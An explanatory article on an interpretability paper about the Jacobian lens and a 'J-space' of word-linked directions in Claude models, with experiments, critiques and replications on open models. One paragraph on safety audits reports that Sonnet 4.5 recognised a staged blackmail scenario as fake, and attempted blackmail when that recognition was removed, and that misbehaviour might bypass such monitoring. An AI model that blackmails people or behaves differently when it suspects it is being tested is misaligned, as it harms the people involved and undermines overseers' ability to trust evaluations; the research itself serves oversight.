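Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder first find directions and then have to work out what each one means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for directions that each make a language model more likely to say a particular word, which serves as the direction's label. The paper reports such directions in Anthropic's Claude models and argues that the models use a few at a time for reasoning that never appears in the output. Because nobody trained the models to do this, it is the strongest claim so far that an ordinary network can develop something like a concept layer by itself.

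The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness which holds that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a small channel that many parts of the brain can read. The researchers use the phrase because these directions seem to play a similar role in Claude, but their experiments can be judged without the theory.

### The Jacobian lens

Each layer of a language model reads and adds to a running vector of activations, and the linear head, a matrix here called W_U, scores every token from the final version. That matrix doesn't suit a vector from a middle layer, because the later layers still have to transform it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces those later layers with one matrix:

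1. *Measure the effect of small changes.* For a vector h_ℓ at layer ℓ and position t, the researchers compute how a tiny change in each entry would alter the final vector at that position and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
2. *Average them.* They average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

   J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

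3. *Read a new activation.* They multiply the activation by J_ℓ, rescale it, and apply the model's own output matrix:

   lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and sorting them gives a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because a direction can affect a word's score in one text for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Suppose a step along direction A raises the later score of "spider" by 2 in almost every text, while a step along direction B raises it by 6 in a text about webs and lowers it by 6 in a text about cars. The average effect is about 2 for A and 0 for B, so the lens associates "spider" with A. The lens identifies words the model is generally disposed to output, now or later, and these may differ from the next word.

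Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token, called that token's J-lens vector. The computation ties each vector to its token, so researchers don't have to guess a label from examples. But the label describes an average effect, and only an experiment can show what the vector does in a particular case.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the middle layers. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares it with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

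A third method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's output, which makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. On a question that led from the planet Mars to the answer "red", Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens ranked "red" first from an early stage.

### What "small" means

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation vector has entries, so there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. Together they may span the whole space, so that some weighted sum of them can rebuild any activation. As with the linearity problem in post-hoc bottlenecks, we would then learn nothing about the model from such a reconstruction.

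The researchers therefore define the *J-space* as all the points reachable by adding at most k J-lens vectors with weights of zero or more, where k is usually no more than 25. For example, three vectors on a sheet of paper might point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. If k is 1, the J-space is three lines running out from the centre, and almost every point on the paper lies outside it. If k is 2, it covers the whole sheet. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 25 vectors at a time reach only a thin part of the space, but the 25 can change from one word to the next.

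Here, "small" means that few words are active at any moment. It doesn't mean that a fixed group of neurons does the computation, or that a person could learn one fixed list of concepts, as they could with the bird bottleneck.

To count the active vectors, the researchers rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding more until another one helped less than a random direction would. The median count in the middle layers was about 25. These vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as a few dozen concepts and less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. *J-Space* notes that a share of the variance is not a share of the dimensions and doesn't translate directly into an amount of information.

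Twenty-five vectors may also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read appeared in the readout at any one point, and one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, before Claude had read most of them. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category through its members.

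### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find out whether the model used it, the researchers measured how far the activation pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and exchanged the two values. If they were 3 and 0.5, they became 0.5 and 3. In symbols, with the two vectors as the columns of V and V⁺ as its pseudo-inverse:

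c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might contain a trace of "8", in which case the swap would edit the answer directly. To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

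Other examples show the model using steps it has not written down. Claude completed a couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers.

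These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions for the same concept might do so just as well. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations on prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a part outside it. They then repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

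| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separately found directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

This is the best evidence that the J-space is more than a readable by-product. Most of what the model represents about China lies outside the J-space, but the small part inside has most of the effect on its answers to these questions. The part outside seems to act mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. However, the experiments left everything outside the swapped directions in place, so they don't show that the J-space would be sufficient by itself, which was one of the four tests for a set of neurons.

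### One swap, several questions

A concept in a bottleneck is useful partly because correcting it can change every answer that depends on it. To look for something similar in Claude, researchers made the same France-to-China swap in several prompts. The capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese, and the continent from Europe to Asia. Anthropic also reports that the currency changed to the yuan. If Claude stored the country separately for each kind of question, the same edit should not have changed all four answers.

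The swap was much less reliable in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words. It gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The swap failed more often for concepts that had been only weakly present in the readout, so the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the vectors for number words may not match the way it represents them. A user who corrected an arbitrary concept could not count on the answer changing to match.

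### What the model does without it

Claude can also use a fact without going through the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part of the prompt that contained the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

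The edit did not change the passage, so the model could have picked up the language from there when it continued the text. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to continue a text whose lines were all about the same length, which requires keeping track of how many characters fit on a line. The researchers changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties, at every position. The model still broke its lines in the same place. When they asked Claude how long a line was, the same edit changed its answer from 46 to 65.

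In one experiment, line lengths were absent from the lens readout while the model was only continuing the text, and appeared when the question required them. In the other, "Spanish" appeared about equally often in all the tasks, including those where changing it had no effect. So a word's presence in the readout doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task, much as a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information it decodes.

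To remove the J-space more generally, the researchers took out the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, over a range of layers. They spared words that the model was likely to say next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its speech. In the strongest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The effects on 14 kinds of task were uneven:

- *Little affected:* classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding an answer in a passage, picking the odd one out, and multiple-choice questions of knowledge.
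- *Worse than an intact Haiku 4.5:* two-step questions, summaries, translation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets, and trivia questions without answer options.

The model also did better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This makes sense if the written steps replace some of what it would otherwise hold in the J-space.

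Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the division as between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The trivia result doesn't fit this description well, since recalling a fact seems no more flexible than choosing it from four options. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. On Haiku 4.5, removing even a modest part of the J-space made open-ended answers incoherent.

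The J-space is readable, but much of the model's computation bypasses it. Unlike a strict concept bottleneck or Steerling-8B, it doesn't give a complete breakdown of an answer. The J-lens shows some intermediate results, and a person has to test whether they affected the answer.

### What the lens misses

Each J-lens vector stands for a single token, so concepts that need several tokens appear as fragments. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers built vectors for about 12,700 common words by averaging activations just before each word would naturally occur. These word vectors worked about equally well for short and long words, but sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

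The readout also doesn't show how its words are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" is consistent with a correct chain of reasoning, but the same words could appear if the model had related them differently. At some positions, the top words make no sense.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. These layers may not yet have formed anything that could be put into words, or they may be too far from the output for the lens to read. In one experiment that supports the first explanation, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about the depth where the readouts become meaningful, the activations jumped to one country or the other, and a measurement that did not use the lens showed the same jump. In the last few layers, the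 readout switches to the word the model is about to produce.

Anthropic also uses the lens in safety audits. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. They don't consider this kind of monitoring sufficient, because well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space.

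### Is it one workspace?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. The most useful objection comes from Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form a single system. Largely separate mechanisms might make some representations available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories.

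The evidence for a shared mechanism is suggestive. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copied J-lens vectors, Claude's rate of reporting a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

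Butlin and colleagues reply that some of this may follow from how the lens works. It selects directions for their effect on later words, so those directions should also have large effects inside the network. They also note that the results for attention heads are averages and could come from heads that each carry only some of the concepts. Since the lens misses concepts without a one-token name, counting its active vectors may give the wrong capacity.

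Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the name, call the finding a landmark. But they point out that the J-space is spread over ordinary units that also carry other information, while their theory predicts that the brain has neurons specialised for the purpose.

### Why would training produce it?

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests why training might produce directions that match words. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts about him before it is clear which it will need. Many later computations might use "basketball", so it helps to store the concept the same way every time, much as programmers agree on a standard format when several programs share data. One of those computations often leads the model to output "basketball", so the direction for the concept tends to line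 up with the direction for the word.

This would explain why the J-lens works even if the model doesn't reason in words. Nanda expects the lens to be an approximation that misses some concepts and shows others that aren't there. He considers the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but isn't convinced of all the details about its structure.

### Replications on open models

Nanda and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 texts to compute the lens.

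| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | weak effect in the expected direction |
| Asking it to hold a concept in mind | moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | replicated, including the effect of swaps |
| Prompts with typing errors | replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
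| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | did not replicate |

The two-step questions are the most important of these. Nanda points out that the vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for "capital city". A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then add a general sense of Frenchness to "capital city" without first identifying France. In that case, swapping the answer should work at least as well as swapping the country. In Claude, swapping the country worked better in the earlier middle layers, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so the explanation could still hold there. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may reflect a weaker model or mistakes in the replication.

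Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and he also found that several meaning "what does this mean" appeared when the model processed puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary, since steering can also damage a model in other ways, but they suggest that a richer vocabulary lets the lens show more.

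The method is easy to apply to other models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* demonstrates it on Qwen with the spider question, and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides a lens for an open model with about 950 billion parameters. Neither establishes whether those models depend on what the lens shows. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 may be too weak to do much reasoning before it produces a word, or the method may depend on features that older models lack. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied mainly large models, and say they don't know whether smaller ones have a smaller J-space, a less reliable one or none. The strongest causal evidence therefore comes from Claude, whose weights are not public.
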